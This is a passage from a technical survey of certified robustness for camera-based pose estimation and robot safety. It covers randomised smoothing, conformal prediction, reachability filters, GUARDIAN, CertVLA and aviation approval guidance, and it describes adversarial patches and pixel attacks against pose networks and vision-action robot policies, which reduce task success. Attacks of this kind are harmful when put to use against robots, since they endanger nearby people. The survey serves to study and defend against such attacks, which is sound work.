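Researchers first used randomised smoothing on image classifiers, where the result is the class predicted most often across noisy copies of an image. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) extended it in *Detection as Regression* to numerical outputs, such as the edges of a box around an object. They add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$ to every pixel value, run the system on each noisy copy and report the median output. The median is a better choice than the mean because one extreme output can move the mean by any amount. This matters for pose estimation too, since PnP sometimes returns positions many metres off, as in the tests of DREAM.

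Let $h_p(x)$ be the output that a share $p$ of the noisy copies of image $x$ stay below, so that $h_{0.5}(x)$ is the median. If an attacker changes the image by $\delta$, and the Euclidean length of $\delta$ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is less than $e$, then

$$h_{\Phi(-e/s)}(x)\ \le\ h_{0.5}(x+\delta)\ \le\ h_{\Phi(e/s)}(x)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. The bound holds because the noisy copies of the original and the changed image overlap. Take any threshold, such as an estimated distance of 1.05 m, and suppose that a share $p$ of the outputs for the original image lie below it. Whatever the network computes, the attack can't reduce this share below $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-e/s)$. If $p=\Phi(e/s)$, that minimum is exactly one half. At least half of the outputs then stay below 1.05 m, and so does the median.

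*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that such worst-case bounds depend on a model only through its smoothed value, so smoothing can be applied to any model without changing it. The bound also applies when starting from the attacked image. A robot that receives such an image can compute the percentiles around it, and the median for the unaltered image must lie between them.

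Like the proofs by Kouvaros and colleagues, these bounds limit how far the output can move, not how far it is from the truth. Chiang and colleagues also bound each output separately, which would give six ranges for a pose. Angles would need extra care, because −179 and 179 degrees are almost the same direction but fall at opposite ends of a sorted list.

### Sampling error and computing time

Engineers have to estimate the percentiles from a limited number of noisy copies of each image. Chiang and colleagues used 2,000 copies and widened each bound until it was valid with 99.999 percent confidence. For the 96th percentile, this means taking roughly the 1,955th of the 2,000 sorted outputs instead of about the 1,918th.

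At 10 ms per image, 2,000 runs take 20 seconds. Image classification usually uses even more runs, with 100,000 noisy copies of each image for a 0.1 percent chance of wrongly declaring it robust, according to Voráček's *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024). Voráček's method checks the results as they arrive and stops once there are enough to decide whether the image is robust, which might take only ten copies. This saves the most runs in clear cases, but even ten per frame would be too slow for many robots.

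Noise also makes the system less accurate. Smoothing reduced the YOLOv3 object detector's average precision on ordinary photographs from 48.7 percent to 31.9 percent, even with a second network that removed noise from each copy. Chiang and colleagues could guarantee a precision of only 4.2 percent against changes of length 0.36. This guarantee may be very loose, because an attack they ran on the smoothed detector reduced the share of objects it found by just 1.1 percent. However, the attack took only 20 steps and estimated each gradient from five noisy copies, so a stronger one might have done more damage.

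### Large images need too much noise

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and $s$ is 0.25. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, and changing each by one grey level, or 1/255, gives a length of

$$e=\frac{\sqrt{12{,}288}}{255}\approx 0.43$$

Since $e/s$ is about 1.74, the new median lies roughly between the 4th and 96th percentiles of the original outputs. If those percentiles are 0.97 and 1.05 m, the attack can't move the smoothed distance outside that range.

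For an image of 640 by 480 pixels, the same one-level change has a length of 3.76, and $e/s$ is about 15. Only about one noisy copy in $10^{51}$ would then exceed the upper percentile, so no practical number of samples could locate it. With 2,000 copies and 99.999 percent confidence, the largest usable length is about 0.63. Using the 4th and 96th percentiles again would require noise with a standard deviation of 2.16, more than twice the difference between black and white.

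Shrinking the image before adding the noise would help. If software averages blocks of pixels to produce a 64 by 64 image, a one-level change to the original changes the smaller image by at most one level, and that change has a length of at most 0.43. But each new pixel then covers about 10 by 8 old ones, which makes it harder to place keypoints precisely.

Neither size helps much against a printed patch or a planted object. A change in a single colour value from black to white already has a length of 1. A 60 by 60 pixel trigger that changes every value it covers by 100 levels has a length of about 41.

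### Certificates for regression

Miri Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models*, use a compromise between the mean and the median. They sort the noisy outputs, discard a fraction $\alpha$ at each end and average the rest. The user chooses an acceptable range, such as 5 m either way. If each noisy output falls in that range with probability $q$, the trimmed average of $n$ outputs does so with a probability of at least

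$$\sum_{k=0}^{[\alpha n]}\binom{n}{k}(1-q)^k q^{\,n-k}$$

where $[\alpha n]$ is the number discarded at each end. This is the chance that the bad outputs are few enough for the trimming to remove them all, even if they are all on the same side. With $q=0.9$ and 50 outputs, discarding 15 percent at each end gives a probability of 0.94, and discarding 20 percent gives 0.99.

The experiments applied the method to DSAC*, which estimates a camera's position from one photograph, using three outdoor scenes from the Cambridge Landmarks dataset. The tolerance was 1 m in one scene and 5 m in the other two. Most of the 1,633 images received a certificate, but others did not, including some with bad lighting, an awkward viewpoint or a blocked view.

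The certified changes were tiny. With the settings used, the certified length is at most about 0.16, even if every noisy output is acceptable. Spread evenly over a colour image of 854 by 480 pixels, that is less than a twentieth of a grey level per value, assuming pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1. The estimate of $q$ also had only 75 percent confidence, so for any one image the chance that it was too high could be up to one in four.

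Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, object that these certificates count only how many outputs are acceptable and ignore how the output changes with the image. Their method, presented in July 2026, returns to the mean and uses the variance $C$ of the noisy outputs and the steepness $g$ of the smoothed function. A change of length $R$ can shift the smoothed output by at most

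$$Rg+\sqrt{C-s^2g^2}\,\sqrt{\exp(R^2/s^2)-1-R^2/s^2}$$

The first term is the shift if the output keeps changing at its present rate, and the second allows for changes in that rate. A tighter version also uses the mean and known limits on the output.

In one test, the network estimated the rotation of a handwritten digit to within 10 degrees. The average certified length over 100 digits was 0.210, compared with 0.120 for α-smoothing. In the other, it estimated a person's age to within six years from a 64 by 64 colour photograph, and the averages were 2.152 and 0.817. A length of 2.152 is equivalent to a change of about five grey levels in every colour value, which is far more than in the camera tests. But the noise had a standard deviation of 0.75, and a network can easily be stable without being accurate, since one that gave everybody's age as 40 would have an unlimited certified length.

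Zhang and Frank also attacked the smoothed digit network. For 2 of the 100 digits, they found a harmful change shorter than the certified length, in one case only 39 percent as long. They attribute this to sampling error, which their confidence level allows for. Their confidence intervals are also valid only in the limit of many samples. This could be a serious problem with PnP, because a rare error of 50 m might not appear in the samples, making the estimated variance much too small.

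Of these methods, only α-smoothing was tested on real pose data, and only for the camera's position, not its orientation. None of the three papers certifies a full 6D pose or the pose of an object that a robot handles.

### Error margins from calibration images

Conformal prediction starts with calibration images, which have known poses and played no part in training. Engineers run the system on each one and calculate an error score. With 99 calibration images, they take the 90th smallest score as the threshold, $\tau$. For a new image, the prediction set contains every answer whose score would be at most $\tau$.

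The set contains the true answer at least 90 percent of the time if the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that every order of the 100 images is equally likely. The new image's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, and for 90 of those ranks it is no larger than $\tau$. This argument needs no assumption about the network or the distribution of its errors, so a bad network still gets 90 percent coverage, but with large prediction sets.

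The number of calibration images limits how strong the guarantee can be. With 99 images, the highest possible level is 99 percent, which is reached by setting $\tau$ to the largest score. A 99.9 percent guarantee requires at least 999 images, and a guarantee that fails at most once in a million cases requires at least 999,999.

### From keypoint regions to possible poses

Yang and Pavone (2023), in *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees*, applied this method to keypoints. For keypoint $k$, let $v_k$ be the highest cell of the heatmap, $c_k$ the probability in that cell and $y_k$ the true position. The score for an image is

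$$\max_k\ c_k\left\|y_k-v_k\right\|$$

so it is largest when the network is confident and wrong. Because the score uses the worst keypoint, a score of at most $\tau$ puts every keypoint within $\tau/c_k$ of its detected position. With $\tau=1$ pixel, a peak probability of 0.25 gives a circle with a radius of 4 pixels, and a peak probability of 0.05 gives one of 20 pixels. A second version of the method uses ellipses that follow the shape of the heatmap.

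The circles then define a set of possible poses, which contains every pose that places all the keypoints inside their circles:

$$\left\{(R,t)\ :\ \left\|\pi(Rp_k+t)-v_k\right\|\le \tau/c_k\ \text{ for every } k\right\}$$

The true pose is in this set exactly when all the true keypoints are in their circles, so the 90 percent guarantee also applies to the pose set, without any linear approximation of PnP.

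A program can easily check whether a given pose belongs to the set, but the set's shape is complicated. To get a single estimate, Yang and Pavone repeatedly choose three keypoints, pick a random point in each of their circles and compute the poses that fit. They average the poses that belong to the set. They then bound how far any pose in the set could be from this average by solving a simpler optimisation problem, whose answer can't be lower than the true maximum. In their tests, the bound almost always equalled the true maximum. This took about eight seconds per image, or 0.1 seconds for a looser bound.

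The tests used eight objects from LINEMOD Occlusion, with 200 images for calibration. At both the 90 and 60 percent levels, the share of images whose pose set contained the true pose was mostly within 5 percentage points of the target. The 1,214 test images included the 200 calibration images, which moved the results slightly closer to the target.

The error bounds were often reasonably tight, but for some images the rotation bound was 180 degrees, which any orientation satisfies. Bounds can widen quickly, as the earlier example of an object 60 pixels wide at a distance of 1 m shows. If each edge may be off by 4 pixels, the distance is between 0.88 and 1.15 m, and if each may be off by 20 pixels, it is between 0.6 and 3 m. In their conference slides, Yang and Pavone label the rotation bounds "Conservative" at the 90 percent level and "Pretty tight!" at the 60 percent level, where the set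 may miss the true pose four times in ten.

Good coverage also doesn't guarantee a useful estimate. The pose sets for the egg box had about the intended coverage, but the average pose was accurate in at most 0.18 percent of images.

#### Tighter and faster bounds

Yang and Pavone bound the position error with a sphere, although a single camera measures distance much less precisely than sideways position. Shaikewitz, Georgiou and Carlone (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Visual Object Pose Estimation*, use an ellipsoid that can stretch along the camera's line of sight. In their tests, this reduced the volume of the position bound by several orders of magnitude. The rotation bounds were about as good as Yang and Pavone's when both methods used their more precise settings. The fast version of the ellipsoid method took 39 ms per image, less than the keypoint network, and a more precise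 version took 548 ms.

However, Shaikewitz and colleagues calibrated each keypoint separately, so 90 percent coverage of each keypoint did not guarantee 90 percent coverage of the pose. If each of ten keypoints can fall outside its region 10 percent of the time, the guaranteed pose coverage is zero. If the errors were independent, coverage would be $0.9^{10}$, or 35 percent. Across three datasets, the pose sets contained the true pose in 56.5 to 72.9 percent of images. The ellipsoids enclosing these sets contained it in 86.5 to 91.1 percent, but only because they were larger. Yang and Pavone's worst-keypoint score avoids this problem.

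#### Boxes around a runway

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol et al., 2025) applies conformal prediction to the first stage of a landing system, which finds the runway and crops the image around it. If the crop cuts off a corner, the next stage can't locate that corner. Two standard detectors predicted boxes that overlapped well with the true runway but almost never enclosed all of it. Zouzou and colleagues therefore calibrated a margin for each side of the box.

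The target was 70 percent coverage, with each side of the box allowed to fail 7.5 percent of the time. The enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 73.9 to 77.1 percent of images, with average margins of 7 to 12 pixels. A box that misses part of the runway in about a quarter of images is not reliable enough for landing. The method also doesn't bound the pose error. Reaching 99.9 percent coverage with four separate margins would require at least 3,999 calibration images and probably much larger margins.

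### When new images differ from the calibration images

Coverage can fall sharply even without an attack. In *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026) tested Yang and Pavone's method on images of a satellite. Engineers rarely have images taken in orbit for which the pose is known, so they have to calibrate on computer-generated ones. The test images were photographs of a model satellite, some in diffuse light and some under a lamp that imitates direct sunlight. The table gives percentages of test images for a target coverage of 90 percent.

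| Test light | Calibration images | Set contains true pose | Set is empty | Set excludes true pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse | Computer-generated | 80.4 | 11.6 | 8.0 |
| Diffuse | Altered to look real | 93.6 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Direct | Computer-generated | 66.0 | 15.9 | 18.1 |
| Direct | Altered to look real | 92.9 | 4.2 | 2.9 |

An empty set means no pose fits all the keypoint circles, which at least gives the spacecraft a warning. The failures in the last column are more dangerous, because the set looks normal but doesn't contain the true pose. At a target of 70 percent, coverage with computer-generated calibration images was only 10.4 percent in diffuse light and 1.5 percent in direct light.

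To reduce the problem, Chenni and colleagues used a network that makes computer-generated images look like the photographs while keeping the satellite's pose. This restored the coverage, but the median radius of the circles in their example images rose from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111. The method also no longer has a formal guarantee, because measuring how closely the altered images match real ones requires real images with known poses. The network was trained on photographs taken under the same two lights, and such photographs may not be available before a mission.

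#### An attacker breaks the ranking argument

An attacker chooses the image because its error is large, so its score isn't equally likely to take any place in the ranking. If $\tau$ is 1 pixel and an attack moves the predicted keypoint by 40 pixels with a peak probability of 0.25, the score is 10 and the circle is centred on the wrong place with a radius of 4 pixels. If the attacker can do this every time, coverage is zero.

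Shah and colleagues' attacks on human keypoints produced normal-looking peaks in the wrong place. If an attacker moves all the keypoints to fit one false pose, the pose set won't be empty either. Calibrating on attacked images would restore the guarantee only for new images attacked in the same way, and the attacker can change the method after calibration.

### Allowing for an attack in advance

Robust conformal prediction enlarges the set by the most that an attack could change the score. Let $\sigma(x,y)$ be the score of answer $y$ for image $x$, and suppose that no image $x'$ in the perturbation set can raise the score of the true answer by more than $\Delta$. Then

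$$\sigma(x,y)\le\tau\quad\Rightarrow\quad \sigma(x',y)\le\tau+\Delta$$

If the original set would have contained the true answer, the set with threshold $\tau+\Delta$ still contains it after the attack. Coverage is therefore still at least 90 percent, as long as the unaltered images are exchangeable with the calibration images.

Randomised smoothing can supply the proven value of $\Delta$ that engineers need, with the limits on image size described above. Zouzou and colleagues also mention using networks with a known limit on how fast their output can change. Even with these networks, Yang and Pavone's score has no such limit, because it depends on the location of the heatmap's highest cell, which can jump.

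*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) reduces the number of noisy copies needed for smoothing to one per image. Earlier smoothing methods guarantee that a covered image stays covered after the attack, but this method guarantees only the average coverage over attacked images, and an attacker who knows the noise in advance can break that guarantee. No published work appears to test robust conformal prediction on keypoints or 6D pose.

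### Average coverage and a guarantee for one image

Even without an attacker, 90 percent coverage is an average over all images. If 900 of 1,000 images were taken in daylight and 100 at dusk, the prediction sets could contain the true pose for every daylight image and miss it for every dusk image, and coverage would still be 90 percent. A robot that works only at dusk would then have no protection.

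The 90 percent coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. Under the theory that Yang and Pavone use, the true coverage for a given set of 99 images is usually between about 83 and 95 percent. With 200 images, the range narrows to about 86 to 94 percent.

Video raises a related problem because consecutive frames look alike and their errors tend to occur together. A landing system with 90 percent coverage might work throughout nine approaches and fail throughout the tenth. In one test, Shaikewitz and colleagues calibrated on randomly chosen frames of a drone video and tested on the rest. This makes the frames exchangeable within that video, but gives no guarantee for the next flight. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) builds conformal sets for the positions of a person's joints at several future moments and passes them to the robot's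 safety software. It assumes independent data, but an unusual coat could cause errors for a whole shift.

Smoothing bounds apply to each image separately. Their small failure probability comes from noise that the robot samples itself, so an attacker who can't predict the noise can't raise that probability by choosing a difficult image. But the bounds limit only how far an attack can move the smoothed output, whereas a conformal set is meant to contain the true pose.

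Engineers can make conformal guarantees more specific by calibrating separately for each condition. With 99 daylight and 99 dusk images, they can guarantee 90 percent coverage for each group. The robot must then recognise which group a new image belongs to, and each additional condition, such as rain or a wet runway, needs its own calibration images.

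## Safety guarantees for the whole control loop

A bound on the pose error limits where an object could have been when the camera took the picture. But the robot keeps moving while software processes that picture, it needs time to brake, and the next picture may bring a new error. A safety guarantee has to cover all of this, and the robot needs an action that is safe wherever the object might be.

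### Stopping distance

Suppose an arm must stay at least 10 cm from a person's hand. It moves towards the hand at 0.5 m/s, takes 0.1 s to react and brakes at 2.5 m/s², so it travels 5 cm before braking and another 5 cm while braking. If the estimated gap is 25 cm and the error is at most 3 cm, the true gap is at least 22 cm, and an arm that begins its stop now comes to rest at least 12 cm from the hand. If the error could be 15 cm, the true gap may already be 10 cm, which is too close to stop in time. The arm therefore has to begin its stop at an estimated gap of 23 cm with the 3 cm error bound and 35 cm with the 15 cm bound.

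People also move. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, give the distance at which a robot must react to an approaching person:

$$R\ \ge\ v\,t_r+v_h\left(t_r+\frac{v}{a}\right)+\frac{v^2}{2a}+C$$

Here $v$ is the robot's speed, $v_h$ the person's speed (1.6 m/s for walking), $t_r$ the reaction time and $a$ the braking deceleration. $C$ covers measurement error and how far a person can reach in before the sensor responds. The arm in the example needs 0.3 s to stop. A walking person covers 48 cm in that time, which raises the two thresholds to 71 and 83 cm. The looser pose bound still adds 12 cm, but most of the distance now comes from the person's movement.

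Weaker braking can increase the required distance more than greater sensing uncertainty does. In a worked example in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), worsening conditions increase the required distance by 0.956 m, to about 2.86 m. Weaker braking accounts for 0.70 m of the increase, a slower reaction for 0.156 m, and greater sensing uncertainty for 0.10 m. A certificate for the pose estimator would cover only the sensing uncertainty.

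An error of 15 cm is realistic for current networks. In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods…*, Bricher and Müller (2025) tested four ways of locating a person with a colour and depth camera. The most accurate located body parts to within about 15 cm in depth and 5 cm sideways at distances up to 4 m. These limits come from means and standard deviations measured on one person, so individual errors can exceed them. Processing delays alone required up to about 1.4 m of extra distance, depending on the method.

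### Errors in successive frames

A bound that holds for 99.9 percent of images fails about once every 33 seconds at 30 frames per second. A single failure may do no harm, since the arm in the example moves less than 2 cm between frames. But an attack can cause failures in many consecutive frames, and each wrong movement changes the position from which the robot has to recover.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, measured how much of this damage remains after an attack ends. They added an optimised patch to the camera images of a simulated robot controlled by OpenVLA-OFT, removed it after a set time and let the robot continue. After two seconds under the patch, the robot completed only 36.2 percent of a set of long tasks that it always completed without an attack. With a random patch, it completed 95.7 percent. With random errors as large as those the attack caused,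 it completed 89.9 percent, or 87.0 percent if the errors always pointed the same way. The optimised patch therefore put the robot in positions that were unusually hard to recover from. The robot failed only by running out of time, and no object left the workspace, so the result concerns lost tasks more than danger.

### Which states can still avoid danger

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates which states a system can keep safe, whatever disturbances occur within stated limits. Let $c(x)$ be the margin by which state $x$ meets the safety limit, such as the gap to the hand minus 10 cm. The value $V(x)$ is the smallest margin that will occur from then on if the controller always chooses the best command and the disturbances are always the worst possible. Software computes it backwards in time, starting from $V_T(x)=c(x)$:

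$$V_k(x)=\min\left(c(x),\ \max_u\min_d V_{k+1}\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\right)$$

The function $f$ gives the next state after command $u$ and disturbance $d$. When the arm is 25 cm from a stationary hand, its current margin is 15 cm, but the value of this state is 5 cm because the arm needs 10 cm to stop. If the value is negative, no command can guarantee safety.

A safety filter uses these values while the robot runs. It leaves the planned command unchanged if the next state's value cannot fall below zero, and otherwise substitutes the command that keeps the value highest. The standard filter is designed for an exactly known state, so a wrong pose estimate can make it intervene too late.

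In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) avoid this assumption by checking a fixed controller before deployment and treating perception errors as disturbances. In one test, a network estimated a taxiing aircraft's position and heading from camera images. They showed that the aircraft would stay on the runway for 20 seconds if every error stayed within limits that contained 99.68 percent of the errors on test images. At ten images per second, the network processes 200 images in that time. If the errors are independent, there is a 47 percent chance that at least one falls outside the limits. One such error might not take the aircraft off the runway, but the proof would no longer apply. The limits were also based on images that had not been attacked.

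Lin and colleagues ran a second test with a simulated rover, comparing reachability with 10,000 random simulations from each starting state. The simulations missed many unsafe states that the reachability calculation found.

### GUARDIAN: bounding the state at run time

Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, combine a safety filter with network verification. Their attacker can change each input value by up to a known limit. For every image that arrives, a verifier bounds the network's output over all the original images that the attacker could have started from. The software widens this range by the network's largest error on unaltered images, which gives a set $\bar X$ that contains the true state. It then calculates the worst outcome of the planned command:

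$$\Phi(\bar X,u)=\min_{s\in\bar X,\ d}V\big(f(s,u,d)\big)$$

If $\Phi$ is at least zero, the command is safe for every state in the set, and the filter lets it through. Otherwise the filter chooses the command with the highest $\Phi$.

Even the best command may have a negative $\Phi$, because the set can include states that no command can keep safe. The theorem still guarantees that the true state stays safe if it starts safe and two assumptions hold. The first is that, near the edge of the safe region, neighbouring states share a direction of control that never makes any of them less safe. Near the left edge of a runway, for example, steering further right is safer from every possible position. Some command must be able to keep the true state safe, and the filter pushes the control at least as far in the shared direction as that command does, so the filter's command is also safe.

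The second assumption is that the attack and the network's error are small enough for all the endangered states in $\bar X$ to share one such direction. If the aircraft might be close to either edge of the runway, steering right could keep it on the runway or take it off. Engineers can check the first assumption in advance, but the second needs a check at run time. If that check fails, the filter still outputs a command, but without a guarantee.

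Braking is a convenient response for an arm on a fixed base because it helps wherever the hand is. A walking robot has no equally simple option. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes that a humanoid's stopping time depends on its balance controller and on where it is in its stride.

#### Results with and without the filter

Rober and colleagues tested GUARDIAN only in simulation. In the first test, an aircraft taxied at 5 m/s using images of 8 by 16 pixels and had to stay within 10 m of the centreline. The attack changed pixel values by up to 0.021, which is about five levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Without a filter, the aircraft left the runway. With GUARDIAN, it stayed on the runway from the same starting point. Each step took 0.032 s on a desktop processor, well within the 0.1 s available. The paper does not give the network's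 layer sizes.

For about 3 m of the route, $\bar X$ extended past the runway's edge. The filter responded with full right rudder, and all 100,000 sampled trajectories consistent with the calculated sets stayed on the runway. These samples support the theorem, but they cover only one attacked run.

In the second test, a vehicle estimated its position and velocity from its distances to four landmarks rather than from images, using a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. The attack changed each distance by up to 0.05 to push the vehicle out of a 10 by 10 m area. With a standard filter that made no allowance for error in the estimate, the vehicle left the area in some runs. GUARDIAN kept it inside in all 20 runs for each of two landmark layouts and took 0.0042 s per step. It also left a wider margin where the landmarks' arrangement made the estimate easier to disturb.

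Rober and colleagues also compared GUARDIAN with filters based on control barrier functions. A barrier function is positive in the safe region, and the filter limits how quickly its value may fall. In a one-dimensional test with small measurement errors, one such filter let the system cross the safety limit, while two kept it safe but were more cautious than GUARDIAN. When the possible error doubled, one of the cautious filters could no longer find a valid command. The test was very simple, and these filters were not designed to resist attacks.

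Both parts of the method are hard to scale up. DREAM's images have 2,400 times as many pixels as those in the taxiing test, and Luo and Liu's joint verification of a keypoint detector took at least several seconds per case. Reachability becomes much harder as the number of state variables grows. Lin and colleagues used 101 grid points for each of the aircraft's three variables, or about a million in total. A freely moving object needs 12 variables for its pose and velocities, and 101 points for each would make a grid of about $10^{24}$. GUARDIAN's theorem also covers only one control input at a time. The landmark vehicle had two, but Rober and colleagues could treat them as separate systems.

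### CertVLA: erasing a patch without finding it

Vision-language-action policies may have no pose estimate to bound, so *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) certifies the actions instead. The assumed attacker can change pixels in any way inside one region of each camera image. The region must fit in a square of known size but may move between images.

CertVLA covers parts of the image with overlapping masks, arranged so that every permitted patch fits entirely under at least one mask. For example, masks 75 pixels wide, placed every 38 pixels, can hide any patch up to 38 pixels wide. Because the patch's location is unknown, CertVLA applies the masks in pairs. It first computes an action $A_i$ with mask $i$ alone, then adds each possible second mask $j$ in turn and computes the actions $A_{ij}$. At least one of the second masks must hide the patch, so if $A_i$ agrees with all the $A_{ij}$,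 it also agrees with the action the policy would output with the patch hidden.

Actions are continuous numbers and never match exactly, so CertVLA accepts $A_i$ if

$$\max_j\frac{d(A_{ij},A_i)}{Q_{ij}+\epsilon}\le\tau$$

where $d$ measures the difference between two actions and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The scale $Q_{ij}$ is the 95th percentile of the differences that the same two masks cause in runs without an attack. Conformal calibration on other clean runs sets the threshold $\tau$.

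A query is one request to the policy for its next few movements. For each query, CertVLA guarantees that an accepted action lies within this tolerance of a prediction made with the patch erased. If every query in an episode passes, the guarantee covers the whole sequence of actions. If a query fails, CertVLA still executes the most consistent action it found, but the episode is no longer certified.

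This does not yet guarantee that the robot completes its task, so Lu and colleagues add a condition called dual-mask rollout correctness. It requires every run to succeed if all its actions stay within tolerance of such doubly masked predictions. CertVLA assumes this about the policy, the task and the surroundings but does not prove it. The condition could fail if two masks hide the object that the robot has to pick up.

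#### Completed and certified tasks

Lu and colleagues tested four policies on the simulated LIBERO tasks, against patches and against adversarial textures on objects. The table gives average percentages of episodes. An episode is certified if the robot completed the task and every query passed.

| Policy | Patch: completed | Patch: certified | Texture: completed | Texture: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
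| OpenVLA, retrained with masks | 94.00 | 82.50 | 70.25 | 56.25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.00 | 94.00 | 78.00 | 76.75 |
| π0 | 83.50 | 61.75 | 84.00 | 62.50 |
| π0.5 | 90.75 | 76.50 | 94.50 | 88.50 |

The averages hide some weak results. Against textures on the longest tasks, OpenVLA-OFT completed 40 percent and the retrained OpenVLA 37 percent.

The certified rates count successful runs under the attacks that Lu and colleagues tried, so they are not lower limits on success under every possible patch. A permitted patch can't produce a false certificate, but one designed to make the masked predictions disagree might prevent certification.

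On a real arm doing a pick-and-place task, π0.5 succeeded in nine of ten trials without a patch and four of ten with the patch. When CertVLA was added, it succeeded in six of ten trials with the patch, and three of those runs were certified. The improvement from four to six could easily be due to chance.

### A safety limit or agreement with a prediction

GUARDIAN enforces a physical limit, such as the edge of a runway or a minimum distance of 10 cm from a hand. An arm that stops and never finishes its work still satisfies this limit. To calculate how the limit constrains the robot, engineers need a model of how the robot moves and a network that estimates the relevant state.

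CertVLA needs neither, but its certificate includes no physical limit. If the policy would bring the robot to 5 cm from a hand when the patch is erased, an action that does the same can pass every check. The masks might also hide the hand, and the reference prediction would then not account for it.

The two methods also cover different attacks. GUARDIAN's guarantee covers small changes to every pixel, while CertVLA's covers any change within a small region. A printed patch usually exceeds GUARDIAN's limit on pixel values, and faint noise across the whole image exceeds CertVLA's limit on size. A robot exposed to both attacks would need a guarantee for a combined perturbation set, which running the two methods together doesn't provide.

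### False stops and lost performance

A looser pose bound makes the robot slower even when it doesn't force a stop. If the estimated distance to a stationary hand is 30 cm, the arm in the first example can move towards the hand at about 0.71 m/s with a 3 cm bound, but only 0.31 m/s with a 15 cm bound.

Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, measured how caution trades off against collisions. Their filter predicts how the uncertainty of the estimate will change as the robot moves. In simulation, one vehicle had to avoid another that was steering to hit it, with deliberately noisy measurements. These are the results for the highest initial uncertainty:

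| Filter | Runs with a collision (%) | Runs in which the filter stepped in (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 | – |
| Trusts the estimate | 24.3 | 19.7 |
| Largest fixed margin | 4.1 | 52.7 |
| Predicts the uncertainty | 0.1 | 91.3 |

The filter that treated the estimate as correct prevented almost no collisions because it acted too late. The filter with a fixed margin worked better, but new measurements kept shifting the estimate and used up the margin. The high intervention rate in the last row is partly due to the test setup, since every run began only 30 cm outside that filter's unsafe region.

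Predicting the uncertainty can also reduce unnecessary interventions. In a test with a simulated car, the predictive filter and the largest fixed margin both prevented every collision in 2,000 runs. The predictive filter changed the car's steering in 29 percent of time steps, compared with 49 percent for the fixed margin.

Paudel and Borquez's guarantee covers random noise, not attacks, and it applies to each instant separately. In the pursuit test, the guaranteed chance of avoiding a collision was at least 98.9 percent at any given moment, which is much weaker than the same guarantee for a whole run. They also used a neural network to approximate the value function, which avoids the huge grid but can introduce errors. Where they could compare it with a grid solution, the network marked about 4 to 9 percent of the unsafe region as safe.

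In factories, people just walking past can cause many of a robot's stops. Bajrami and colleagues used cameras to record where people went around two working robot cells, then proposed new protective fields for a safety engineer to review. In one cell, the safety distance shrank from 1.744 to 1.435 m. Average productivity across the two cells rose by 9 percent. A pose bound 12 cm looser would cancel more than a third of that reduction in safety distance. A smaller field also requires the robot to move more slowly or brake harder, so shrinking it further isn't always better.

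If the robot stopped whenever a query failed, π0 would lose the 21.75 percent of simulated patch episodes that it completed without a certificate in CertVLA's tests. Stops would also be common without an attack, because Lu and colleagues set the threshold so that up to half of clean episodes may contain a failed query. A higher threshold would cause fewer stops but let certified actions differ more from the predictions made with the patch erased.

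## What safety approval requires and what certificates can supply

A manufacturer seeking approval for an aircraft or an industrial robot has to show that the machine is safe enough for its intended use. Engineers often do this with a safety case, a documented argument that lists the hazards, the protection against each one and the evidence that the protection works. The main rules for aircraft and industrial robots don't currently require a mathematical certificate as part of that evidence, although some require protection against deliberate attacks.

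### Aviation

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in 2024. In it, the agency asks manufacturers to verify that a trained network remains stable under expected disturbances, such as sensor noise, and robust in adverse conditions, such as snow or fog. For robustness, it suggests test cases that include unfamiliar and adversarial inputs. EASA calls formal methods promising for verifying robustness but notes that they seem limited to local evaluations. It suggests using them to find adversarial inputs that engineers can add to the training data. A verifier used this way works as an attack tool and produces test evidence.

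Formal methods have a larger role when engineers convert the trained network to run on the aircraft's computer. EASA expects that such methods will be necessary to check that the conversion has preserved the network's properties. Rounding the weights, as on the small drones that Hanfeld and colleagues attacked, produces a different network, so a proof about the original doesn't automatically apply to the converted one.

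The European rules are still changing. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its guidance, which also covers operations with no human present, and took comments until August. Both were proposals in September, when EASA (2026) described them to a conference of aviation authorities and listed robustness testing among the evidence it expects. SAE International and EUROCAE are also drafting an industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, ED-324. They planned to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December.

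The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) leaves the type of evidence open. Under existing rules, the designer must show that a system performs its intended function and that failures are "mitigated to an acceptable level". The FAA expects rigorous testing and analysis, and mentions formal methods only as a possible part of future assurance. It works out the details with each company and wants to gain experience with lower-risk functions first. In the usual safety analysis, engineers list the ways a component can fail and trace the effects, but the FAA acknowledges that they may be unable to identify a neural network's abnormal behaviour in advance.

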